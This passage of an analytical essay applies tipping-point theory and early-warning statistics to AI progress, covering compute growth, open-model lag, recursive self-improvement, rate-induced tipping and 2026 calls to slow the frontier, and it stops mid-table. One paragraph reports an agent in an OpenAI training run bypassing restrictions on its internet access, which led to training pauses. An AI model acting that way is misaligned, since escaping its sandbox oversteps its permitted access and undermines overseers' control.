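Suppose first that stability depends on the amount of compute itself. The natural time scale is then the time in which compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7:

12 / ln 5 ≈ 7.5 months

Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate moves this only between 6.7 and 8.7 months.

Now suppose that stability depends on the logarithm of compute, so that every tenfold increase does the same damage, and that the threshold lies three orders of magnitude away. The driver's time scale is

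3 / log₁₀ 5 ≈ 4.3 years

The choice of three orders of magnitude is arbitrary. A threshold one order of magnitude away would give 1.4 years, and a threshold six orders away would give 8.6 years.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, while the long-run trend in compute is exponential. Capability, at least as the ECI measures it, therefore looks more like a function of the logarithm of compute, which is some reason to prefer the logarithm. But stability may depend on something other than capability. If it depends on how many copies of a model a developer can run at once, compute itself is the better guess.

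Whether stability depends on compute or on its logarithm greatly affects how early the warning signs appear, even if the threshold is in the same place. If the threshold is a fold at 1,000 times present compute, the driver takes 4.3 years to reach it in either case, and the recovery rate falls as the square root of the remaining distance. The recovery rate has halved and the variance has doubled about 13 months before the threshold if stability depends on the logarithm, but only about two months before if it depends on compute itself. In the second case, the recovery rate a year before the threshold is still 89% of its starting value, and the variance has risen by just 12%.

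If the driver is compute, it seems harmlessly slow for years, but only because stability is not changing and there is nothing to detect. About 63% of the total fall in the square of the recovery rate comes in the last 7.5 months, so that is the relevant time scale.

Efficiency gains shorten both figures if the threshold is a level of effective compute. The figures fall to 4.4 months and 2.6 years if efficiency triples each year, and to 3.1 months and 1.8 years if it grows tenfold each year.

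### What could count as recovery

A recovery time is defined only when there is a disturbance and something that undoes it. Possible examples in AI are easy to think of, but each belongs to a different system.

The fastest process that could count as recovery is the work of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A bad batch of data can push the model's error up, and further training usually brings it back down. If this takes a day, the ratio of recovery time to driving time is tiny on either reading. But growth in compute from one model to the next doesn't drive what happens inside a single run. The driver there would be something that changes during the run, such as the size of the optimiser's steps.

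Competition is a closer match to recovery, because rivals try to close the gap when one developer pulls ahead. Epoch AI has measured how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was 4 months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher raises the lag to 6 months.

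Other comparisons mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make a 4-month lag nearly 8 months.

A lag is the same as a recovery time if we assume that the leader advances steadily and followers close the gap at a rate proportional to its size. The gap then settles at the leader's speed multiplied by the recovery time. Epoch AI's average gap is 8 ECI points and the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so the recovery time would be 8/14 of a year, or about 7 months. This is closer to the strict test than to the lenient one.

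That estimate depends heavily on the assumption, however. Followers might stay a steady distance behind the leader for reasons unrelated to any pull towards it, such as buying the same chips. Measuring recovery time directly would require finding an unusually large lead and recording how long it took to shrink to its normal size. One obvious case began in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By the end of January 2025, Epoch AI was describing DeepSeek-R1, an open model, as a rival to OpenAI's o1. This also suggests a recovery time of about four months, though based on a single disturbance.

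The lag is also changing, and the sources disagree on the direction. Epoch AI found an average lag of 3 months for January 2023 to October 2025, so its general lag has grown slightly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the lag in cyber capabilities had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7. If the lag were a recovery time, the general series would show critical slowing down and the cyber series would show faster recovery.

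Users and institutions adjust more slowly. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities spread without safeguards. The gap therefore shows how long they have to adjust, not how long adjustment takes. For laws or professional training, a few years seems more realistic than a few months. Physical capacity is also slow to build, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years. That would be a fair recovery time if the disturbance were the loss of such a data centre.

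These candidates give the following ratios, with compute growing 5 times a year and no allowance for efficiency:

| Candidate | Recovery time | Ratio if stability depends on compute | Ratio if it depends on the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser settling within a run | 1 day (assumed) | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| Open models catching up, lenient test | 4 months | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Open models catching up, strict test | 6 months | 0.8 | 0.12 |
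| Rebuilding a very large data centre | 2.1 years | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Laws and institutions adjusting | 5 years (assumed) | 8 | 1.2 |

All of them are stand-ins. The most favourable entry for competition, 0.08, is right at the limit of what Clarke and colleagues found workable, since runs at their limit of 0.1 started with a recovery time of about 0.075 of the time left. The 0.08 also assumes that efficiency doesn't matter. If efficiency triples each year, the ratio becomes 0.13, and if it grows tenfold each year, the ratio becomes 0.19.

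The ratio is 0.08 only at the start. It would pass 1 about nine months before the threshold, when much of the early-warning signal had yet to appear.

So the driver could be slow enough for early-warning statistics only if stability depends on the logarithm of compute, the threshold is far away, and recovery takes a few months at most. Nothing rules out this combination, but it relies on the optimistic assumptions in the table, and no independent evidence supports it.

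### An unsteady driver

The theory also requires the driver to change at a consistent pace. The apparently steady trend of 5 times a year over six years hides a good deal of variation.

Training compute has become a worse proxy for whatever drives frontier progress. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released a month later, though it labels both figures speculative. By these estimates, GPT-5 used roughly an eighth of the compute, yet it scored slightly higher on the ECI (150.0 against 147.4, with overlapping uncertainty ranges). Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

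The clearest jump came with reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since they arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. A trend fitted before September 2024 would have underestimated the speed of later progress.

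Compute growth may also slow. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and expects it to reach an economic limit of about 9 months around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced the contribution from longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Chip supply could also limit growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's total supply, which they can't do forever. If training compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would take 7.5 years instead of 4.3 to reach a threshold three orders of magnitude away. A slower driver would improve the time-scale ratio, but the change of pace would make any forecast based on the old trend wrong.

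Developers also interrupted training in 2026 for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training with tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

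A short pause hardly affects the long-run trend. With compute growing fivefold a year, two weeks of growth adds about 6%. An open-ended pause at a leading developer could matter much more, especially to a series that contains only record-setting models. These pauses were a reaction to the models' behavior, so the driver was not purely external.

### Forecasting from past stability

Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, examined how forecasts perform when the driver's speed changes. They estimate the recovery rate in a moving window and fit a straight line to its square. Near a fold, if the driver moves at constant speed, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold. They extend the fitted line over a fixed horizon and predict tipping if it ends below a chosen cut-off.

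In the textbook case, the method works only close to the threshold and over short horizons. Its skill falls quickly further out, even though the simulated system meets every assumption. Ashwin and colleagues then made the driver rise and fall back. On average, it peaked beyond the threshold in half the cases and stopped short in the rest. Stability declines at first in both, so early data do little to distinguish them. Skill was much lower than in the textbook case, and it vanished when the forecast was made too early or looked too far ahead. A developer that halts a training programme as it approaches some limit would create much the same problem.

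An exponential driver causes a different error. Suppose again that stability depends on compute itself, that compute grows 5 times a year, and that the analyst knows the recovery rate and its present rate of change exactly. Two years before the threshold, a straight-line extrapolation puts it almost 15 years away. One year before, the estimate is still 2.5 years. The estimates are too late because most of the growth in compute comes just before the threshold. A real analyst would fit the line to past data, when change was slower, and so would put the threshold even later. If stability depends on the logarithm of compute, the straight line is correct for as long as the growth rate holds.

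The "accelerating cascades" of the title are a different case, in which a slow system drives a faster one. Ashwin and colleagues call the slow system upstream and the fast one downstream. While the upstream system changes gradually, so do conditions downstream. When the upstream system tips, those conditions suddenly start changing much faster, and the downstream system may tip as well before the upstream shift has finished.

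In one set of simulations, the upstream system affected the downstream one throughout, in proportion to its own state, and the early warning kept some skill. In another set, downstream conditions changed only while the upstream system was tipping, and forecasts for the downstream system were no better than guessing except during that shift. The downstream system still tipped at an ordinary fold, but its earlier record held no information about the upstream influence, which had not yet begun.

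How research gets done could be the upstream factor for AI. If developers came to rely on AI systems for most of their research within a year or two, the pace of progress might change in a way that no one could have foreseen from earlier model scores, so even a long, clean record from the period of human-led research might be of little use.

### AI progress as its own driver

Developers say that this change has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from staff writing code by hand to agents writing and editing whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent, and that code output per person has reached 8 times its earlier level. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises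 from near zero in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. His best guess is that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a new model changed the research process before its public release.

The companies' figures are all self-reported, and they measure how much staff use AI, not how much faster research goes. Epoch AI found a smaller but more informative change in OpenAI's Codex codebase, where the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. That figure also measures code, which is only one input to research.

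A test by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also provides direct evidence of weak feedback. The test, reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, improved little on the contest's 78th record. This was a hard starting point because people had already found the easy gains, but frontier developers are in a similar position with their own training methods.

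*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the feedback could sustain itself. It models AI development as a set of loops in which better AI raises research output and research output improves AI. The result depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In a single loop with a product of 0.5, for example, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total settles at 2%. With a product above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

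A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the present feedback loops below the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops appear to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish getting better at AI research benchmarks from getting better at broader useful work, so fast progress on the benchmarks need not mean much progress in that work. The calculation's inputs are uncertain, and Ho notes that published estimates of the returns to software research lie on both sides of the critical value of 1.

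Even feedback below that level is a problem for early-warning statistics, because the standard equation treats the driver as a given function of time. If each model helps to build the next, a model that is unusually good for its date speeds up the driver, and part of that deviation returns in the next model. An analyst can then no longer assume that removing the trend takes out the outside influence and leaves residuals that come only from the system itself.

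One might instead treat the feedback itself as what loses stability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, R, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is below 1, the effect of an improvement fades over successive development cycles, and when R is above 1, it compounds. R need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability, and it can do so before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid without R crossing 1.

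This is the closest thing in the AI literature to a ball in a flattening bowl, and it gives another candidate for the recovery time. Suppose that a fraction R of each improvement's effect survives from one cycle to the next. The lag-1 autocorrelation between cycles is then R, which would rise towards 1 as the theory predicts. With a six-month cycle, the recovery time is about 9 months at R = 0.5 and 4.7 years at R = 0.9. The second figure is longer than compute would take to grow a thousandfold at its present pace.

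## Tipping caused by the speed of change

In the cases above, a fast driver delayed a shift or hid its warning signs, but the shift still happened because the driver crossed a threshold. In rate-induced tipping, the shift happens because the driver slides the bowl out from under the ball too quickly for the ball to follow. A system can therefore tip even when it is far from any threshold.

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) proposed dividing tipping into bifurcation-induced, noise-induced and rate-induced types, and showed that a simple model of the global climate can tip in all three ways.

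### The critical rate

The critical rate is the speed of change above which the system no longer follows its stable state. In the simplest version that Ashwin and colleagues give, the system has a fixed recovery rate α, and its stable state moves at a constant speed. The system then trails behind by a distance of speed/α. Ashwin and colleagues assume that it tips if this lag reaches a fixed distance R, the tipping radius. The critical speed is therefore

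α × R

If a system recovers in a month and its tipping radius is 3 units, it can follow a stable state that moves at up to 3 units a month.

The relevant speed is that of the stable state, which may be very different from the speed of the driver. If a small change in the driver moves the stable state a long way, the system can tip even while the driver seems to be changing slowly.

### A worked example

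In most real systems the pull towards the stable state weakens with distance, and the simplest equation with this property is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here λ is the driver and μ is a positive constant. For any fixed λ, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ. In the ball-and-bowl analogy, these are the bottom and the rim of the bowl. Changing λ slides the bowl sideways without changing its shape. The recovery rate is 2√μ for every fixed λ, so the system does not lose stability at any value of λ.

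Now let λ rise at a constant rate r. The position of the ball relative to the moving bowl is y = x + λ. Its rate of change is the sum of the rates of x and λ, which gives

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

This is an ordinary fold in which μ − r is the remaining distance to the threshold. If r is below μ, the ball settles at y = −√(μ − r), some way up the side of the bowl, and recovers from small disturbances at the rate 2√(μ − r). If r is above μ, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so the ball slides over the rim wherever it started.

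The critical rate is therefore μ. The pull back towards the bottom of the bowl is strongest at y = 0, halfway to the rim, where it equals μ. If the bowl moves faster than μ, the ball cannot keep up.

When μ = 1 and the driver is stationary (r = 0), the recovery rate is 2. Raising r to 0.5 lowers the recovery rate to about 1.41 and increases the variance by 41%. The ball still follows the bowl indefinitely at that speed, but it escapes at r = 1.1.

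The recovery rate at rest (α) and the distance from the bottom of the bowl to its rim (R) are not enough to find the critical rate. Here R is 2 units, and α × R gives a critical rate of 4, four times the true value, because the formula ignores that the pull back to the bottom weakens near the rim. Ashwin and colleagues correct for this with an "effective" radius of 0.5, but they can calculate that radius only because they already know the critical rate from the full equation.

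The critical rate also depends on where the ball starts. If a shock has pushed the ball past the middle of the slope, to y = 0.5 for example, the critical rate is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. A system that has just had a shock can therefore tip at a speed that it previously withstood for years.

### What a record at a safe speed can show

Suppose the driver in the example has always moved at r = 0.9, just below the critical rate. The variance is then about three times as high as it would be with the driver at rest, and the autocorrelation is also higher. But both have been that high throughout the record, so Kendall's tau would be close to zero. Early-warning statistics are used to detect a rise, and a constant speed doesn't produce one, even when it is dangerously close to the critical rate.

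The recovery rate declines over time only if the speed itself creeps up. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, point out that a gradual increase in speed is mathematically a slow passage through a fold. The usual theory then applies, with the driver's speed in the place of the driver. The requirement of slow change moves along with it. If the speed rises at a constant acceleration a, the time-scale ratio is

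a / (2(μ − r)^(3/2))

so it is the acceleration that must be small compared with recovery.

For AI, it therefore matters again whether compute or its logarithm is used. If a stable state moves in proportion to the logarithm of compute, steady exponential growth moves it at a constant speed, and the statistics would show no trend even at 99% of the critical rate. If the state moves in proportion to compute itself, its speed grows fivefold each year, as compute does. In the worked example, the recovery rate would then fall to half its resting value only about two months before the speed became critical.

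A sudden speed-up is even worse for the method. When the driver in the example runs at r = 0.5 for 100 units of time and then jumps to r = 1.1, the ball takes 7.6 more units to reach the point where the rim would be if the driver stopped. If the driver stops before then, the ball rolls back to the bottom, but if the driver stops later, the ball does not return. A standard rolling window would by then be about 50 units long, and only 15% of its data would come from after the jump. With a jump to r = 2, the ball reaches the same point in 1.4 units, or two recovery times.

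The clearest sign of trouble during those 7.6 units is that the ball keeps falling further behind. The standard procedure would treat much of this movement as a trend and remove it.

### Short bursts of speed

A system can avoid tipping if its driver exceeds the critical rate only briefly. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) uses the equation above with μ = 1 and a driver that starts from rest, speeds up, slows down and stops after moving a total distance of 3. The system tips only if the driver's top speed exceeds 3, which is three times the critical rate for steady movement.

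The same calculation for any total distance L gives a critical top speed of

L / (L − 2)

The critical speed is 1.2 for a distance of 12 and approaches 1 as the distance grows. For a distance of 2 or less there is no critical speed, because even if the bowl jumps there instantly, the ball is still inside the rim and rolls to the new bottom. Rate-induced tipping therefore requires a change that is both fast enough and large enough.

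### Fast passage and safe overshoot

Rate-induced tipping is easy to confuse with two other effects of a fast driver, both of which involve an ordinary threshold.

One case is the delayed tipping described earlier, in which the system would also tip if the driver covered the same range slowly. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* reports that the delay in its combustion experiments grew with the speed of the change, and that the delayed shift was larger than a slow change would have caused.

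The other is a safe overshoot, in which the driver crosses a threshold but the dangerous conditions end before the system has moved far. Here a slow driver tips the system and a fast one does not. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin, 2026) gives an example in which the driver rises from 0 to 1.7, and the system's original stable state disappears while the driver is between about 0.61 and 1.09. At the slowest of three speeds, the driver spends 38 units of time in this range and the system tips. At the fastest, it spends 1.4 units there and the system recovers. At an intermediate speed, it spends 7 units there, and some noisy runs tip while others do not.

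The limit for a safe overshoot follows an inverse-square law, which Ritchie and colleagues cite from earlier work. If the time beyond the threshold halves, the driver can go about four times as far past it without causing tipping.

Repeating the same change at different speeds would distinguish these cases. If only the fast version tips the system, the tipping is rate-induced. If only the slow version does, the fast one was a safe overshoot. If both do, the change crosses an ordinary threshold. This test is easy in a simulation or a laboratory but impossible with a single historical record, which contains the change at only one speed.

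### Do variance and autocorrelation rise?

Researchers disagree about whether rate-induced tipping gives any statistical warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes write that it gives none, because the system never loses its formal stability. They add that variance and autocorrelation may stay roughly constant or fall slightly while the system follows its moving state.

Ritchie and Sieber (2015) found that both statistics rise, but late. They set the driver's top speed at 2.8, just below the critical value of 3, and added weak noise. About 36% of runs tipped, whereas none would have without the noise.

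Escapes were most frequent 1.5 units of time after the driver reached top speed, when it had almost stopped. This delay was longer when the noise was weaker. The autocorrelation had only just begun to rise at top speed, and the variance rose noticeably only after that. Both still rose before most of the escapes, so Ritchie and Sieber conclude that they can give forewarning.

The disagreement comes from two meanings of stability. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider the bottom of the bowl, whose shape doesn't change, but a lagging ball is no longer at the bottom. In Ritchie and Sieber's model, the slope becomes gentler towards the rim, so the ball recovers more slowly there and its variance rises. In the simplest model of Ashwin and colleagues, the pull grows in proportion to the lag right up to the tipping radius, so the recovery rate stays constant until the system tips and there is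 no warning. Whether a signal exists depends on the shape of the bowl away from the bottom, which an analyst can't see from a single record.

Even in the favourable model, the signal would be hard to use. The system's recovery time at rest is 0.5, so only about three recovery times separate the driver's top speed from the most likely escape, which is too short for a useful rolling window.

### Evidence from algae, flames and oceans

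In *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* (2021), van der Bolt and van Nes looked for a critical rate in a more realistic setting by simulating cyanobacteria, microscopic organisms that live on light, in a laboratory tank. The simulation's parameters come partly from experiments. Too much light damages the cells, but a dense population shades itself. If the light increases slowly, the population has time to grow dense enough to protect itself, but if it increases too quickly, the population collapses.

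The simulated light rose from 100 to 800 units, and the critical rate of increase was about 50 units a day. A population could therefore survive the rise to 800 units if it took slightly more than 14 days, but not if it took slightly less.

Van der Bolt and van Nes also tried temporary increases in light. At the critical rate, the extra light had to last 382 days to cause a collapse, and even an almost instant increase had to last about 112 days. They then raised the light at 48 units a day, just under the critical rate, and added random fluctuations. Collapse was more likely when the fluctuations were correlated over time. The population hardly had time to respond to brief fluctuations, but a long run of extra light could push the effective rate above the critical rate.

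In 2021, van der Bolt and van Nes wrote that nobody had yet observed rate-induced tipping in a real ecosystem, and that it would be hard to prove that speed alone had caused a shift. The closest biological experiments provide weaker evidence. In *The limit of resistance to salinity in the freshwater cyanobacterium Microcystis aeruginosa*, Melero‐Jiménez, Martín‐Clemente and colleagues (2020) raised the salinity for three strains in steps of 1.5-fold or threefold, and found that the rate of increase affected how much salt the cells could tolerate. This shows an effect of speed but doesn't prove that there is a critical rate, because slower increases may simply have given populations more time to evolve resistance before the salt reached a lethal level.

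The physical evidence is better. In *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2017), Tony, Subarna and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a laboratory device in which heat and sound interact, and reproduced it in a model. They first "preconditioned" the system by putting it into a particular starting state, which fits the theory that the critical rate of change depends on where the system starts.

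A complex system may have no single critical rate. Lohmann and Ditlevsen (2021), in *Predictability of tipping points with rate-dependent effects*, report rate-induced collapses of the overturning circulation in a global ocean model. Whether a run collapsed depended very sensitively on both the rate and the starting conditions, and the dependence was not smooth, so a slightly slower change was not reliably safer. They question whether the safe range is well defined in such a system. They also suggest that lingering near the rim before tipping might indicate danger, but they demonstrate this only in much simpler models.

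### Prediction with deep learning

Even if variance and autocorrelation are poor guides, a record might contain other useful information. In *Deep Learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to find it, using three simulated systems. The first is the sliding bowl of Ritchie and Sieber, with the same speed and noise. The second is an oscillating system whose cycle shifts as the driver changes. The third is the "compost bomb", a model of peat soil in which microbes release heat as they decompose carbon, so rapid warming can set off a runaway release of heat and carbon.

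In each system, noise determined whether a given run tipped. For the sliding bowl, Huang and colleagues compared 60,000 runs that tipped with 60,000 that did not, cutting off each series before tipping. The variance rose in both groups, and the autocorrelation did not separate them either. The statistics seemed to reflect the system being dragged away from its stable state, which happened in every run, rather than whether a run would tip.

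This was a hard test for the usual statistics because the window for the sliding bowl had 120 steps, little more than two recovery times, and the detrending removed movements slower than about 100 steps. Windows between 60 and 200 steps gave similar results, but a much longer window would not have helped in this system because the whole burst of speed is so short.

The neural networks did better. They were right in about 60% of cases at 100 steps before tipping and in 95% at 10 steps before, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a series left the range of the runs that never tipped, detected fewer than 20% of the tipping runs over the same period. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to estimate how far the system was from equilibrium.

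These results come with several limits:

- Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each lead time, measured back from the known moment of tipping. A forecaster would not know that moment.
- Stronger noise made the predictions worse.
- They trained the networks on one rate of change and tested them on others. This worked well for the sliding bowl and the compost bomb, but for the oscillating system it worked mainly at rates close to the one used in training.
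- All the data came from known equations. Huang and colleagues could generate as many examples of tipping as they needed.

The last of these is the most serious for AI. AI development has only one history, which contains no labelled examples of the shift a network would have to predict. A network trained on compost models would be useful only if the early signs of tipping were much the same in every system, and the trouble with unseen rates in the oscillating system is a reason to doubt that they are.

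### A warning based on geometry

Ritchie and colleagues instead work out which present states would end in a collapse, given what the driver will do next. The boundary between these states and the safe ones is the rate-induced tipping threshold. It moves over time because the part of the driver's path that still lies ahead keeps changing. To find it, they start from the boundary between collapse and survival at the end of the driver's path and run the equations backwards. The indicator is the distance from the system's current state to this threshold, positive on the safe side.

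They tested it on a small model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, in which the driver is fresh water flowing into the ocean. The flow rises for 100 years, stays at its maximum for 300 or 400 years, and then declines for 200 years. It never crosses an ordinary threshold. Without noise, the circulation survives the 300-year plateau but collapses with the 400-year one. The flow rises at the same rate in both cases, so "rate-induced" here loosely means anything that depends on the driver's path over time.

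Ritchie and colleagues then added noise to the 300-year case, so that some runs collapsed and others survived. They scored each indicator on the same scale as Clarke and colleagues, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. The recovery rate estimated from the record scored around 0.5, and fell below that when the driver had returned to its starting level. The geometric indicator was no better than guessing during the first 100 years. Its score rose over the next 200 years and was close to 1 by year 400, when the fresh water was about to decline.

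A much simpler measure, the saltiness of the northern Atlantic, did almost as well as the geometric indicator once Ritchie and colleagues had chosen the best alarm level for each moment. But that level changes over time, and anyone using the measure in practice would have to know the level in advance. The geometric indicator has a natural alarm level of zero, which worked nearly as well as the best possible one.

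The drawback is that a user must know the system's equations, its current state and the driver's future path, though not its past path. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the future path is rarely known and that the boundary is hard to compute for complex models. Early-warning statistics need none of this information. But when the danger comes from the speed of change, the missing information matters, because a system in a given state may tip under one future path and not under another, and no statistic computed from the past record can distinguish the two cases.

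### What the argument would require for AI

Many worries about AI concern its pace. People might be able to adapt to AI systems of any given ability, but not to the speed at which new abilities arrive. In this theory, the system that could tip is the set of safeguards, evaluations and institutions around AI, and AI capability is the driver. Model scores describe the driver rather than the system that could tip, so the variance of a frontier series would be the wrong thing to measure even if the worry were justified.

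Calling this rate-induced tipping assumes that a workable arrangement exists at every level of capability and that society would reach it given enough time. This is plausible for some risks, such as software flaws, because defenders can use a model that finds a class of flaws to find and repair them. It is less plausible for a model that makes it easy to create a dangerous pathogen. If no amount of time would produce an adequate defence, there is an ordinary threshold in capability, and slower progress only postpones crossing it.

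The next assumption is that catching up gets harder once the lag passes some point. Without it, faster progress would only lengthen the lag. For example, if an evaluation team hires staff in proportion to its backlog and new models start arriving twice as fast, the backlog settles at twice its former size. The argument applies only if institutions are instead like a team that has to skip tests as its backlog grows, and then misses problems that create more work later. Such a team could fall behind permanently.

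The failure must also sustain itself. If regulators fall behind for three years and then recover, the temporary lag may do a great deal of harm, but it is not tipping. Tipping would require something that prevents recovery, such as businesses coming to depend on unsafe systems and resisting attempts to replace them. Finally, the total change in capability must be large enough, since a small change causes no tipping at any speed.

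No fitted model supports these assumptions, and nobody seems to have estimated a critical rate for any institution that deals with AI. By a rough calculation, if training compute grows fivefold a year, institutions that need five years to adjust would settle about 3.5 orders of magnitude behind, and evaluators who need six months would settle about a third of an order of magnitude behind. Whether either lag would make a safeguard fail depends on the tipping radius, which is how outdated the safeguard can be before it stops working, and there are no measurements of that.

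METR's task suite can no longer reliably measure the strongest models, which shows that evaluations can lag behind the models they test. This lag does not show that evaluations are close to tipping, because METR can close the gap by adding harder tasks.

Ecology has a closer parallel than the sliding bowl. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) models ecosystems whose species evolve while conditions worsen. In the model, fast change could cause a collapse before the environment reached its ordinary threshold, and faster evolution made the ecosystem less sensitive to the speed of change. It is reasonable to think, by analogy, that faster adaptation would protect institutions as much as slower AI progress would, but a model of an ecosystem is not evidence for this.

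Measuring the lag directly would be a better way to check for this kind of tipping than looking for rising variance. In the worked example, even when the bowl moves at a constant speed, the ball trails the bottom by 0.29 at half the critical rate and by 0.68 at nine-tenths of it. For AI, one could record the time between the arrival of a new capability and the first adequate test for it, or the first working defence. A growing delay would be a reason for concern even if the theory of tipping did not apply.

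### The calls to slow down

Two calls from 2026 focused on the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators regardless of what others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

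These claims are about speed but not about rate-induced tipping, since none of Amodei's steps depends on a critical rate. More time can help simply because each extra month of testing finds more faults.

Different kinds of tipping call for different policies. If the danger is rate-induced, slowing down helps even if AI eventually reaches the same level of capability. With an ordinary threshold, slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to move the threshold or decide to stop short of it. If a period of danger would end once better defences arrived, passing through it quickly would be safer, according to the mathematics of safe overshoot. This assumes that the defences do arrive, and there is no more evidence for that than for a critical rate.

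A pause also has to come in time. In the worked example, stopping the driver before the ball reaches the rim saves the system completely, but stopping it later has no effect on the outcome. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have helped only if existing safeguards could still catch up.

Others see no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied this, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump went further, promising never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

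Zuckerberg's position is reasonable if the main danger comes from releasing a particular model before it is ready, because the company that built it can hold it back. It is weaker if the danger comes from the overall pace, because when one company waits and its rivals do not, institutions still have to adapt to the rivals' models at almost the same speed.

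## How many observations the statistics need

Even if the driver of AI progress is slow enough and a fold lies ahead, an analyst would still have to estimate variance and autocorrelation from a limited record. Boettiger and colleagues distinguish systems that give no warning from systems whose warning is real but too weak to detect in the available data. The frontier series has so few observations that an analyst would very probably miss even a real warning.

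### Length, sampling interval and recoveries

The number of recovery times a record covers matters most, because the analyst wants to know how fast disturbances fade and needs many examples of them fading. A record that covers few recovery times can provide little information about stability, even if it is long or contains many measurements.

Van der Bolt and colleagues illustrate this with human balance. The corrections that keep a person upright take about a third of a second, so a 30-second recording covers about 90 of them, which is enough. The equipment takes 1,000 readings a second, far more than the analysis needs, because the body does nothing meaningful in a millisecond. But a few decades may be too short for an ice sheet, however often someone measures it.

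To put numbers on this, recall that the lag-1 autocorrelation is φ = exp(−αΔ), where α is the recovery rate and Δ the interval between measurements. Each value equals φ times the previous value plus noise, so an estimate of φ is the slope of a line fitted to each value against the one before it. The squared standard error of such a slope is the variance of the noise divided by n times the variance of the series, where n is the number of measurements. In a settled series, the noise has (1 − φ²) times the variance of the series, which gives

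standard error of φ ≈ √((1 − φ²)/n)

With φ = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17 for 25 measurements and 0.09 for 100.

This formula seems to say that an analyst can reach any precision by measuring more often. But as Δ shrinks, φ approaches 1 for every recovery rate, so fast and slow recovery become harder to tell apart. Converting the error in φ into an error in the recovery rate, as a share of its true value, gives

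relative error of α ≈ √((exp(2αΔ) − 1)/n) / (αΔ)

The table applies this to a record that covers 100 recovery times.

| Interval between measurements | Number of measurements | Autocorrelation φ | Error in the recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 recovery times | 20 | 0.007 | 660% |
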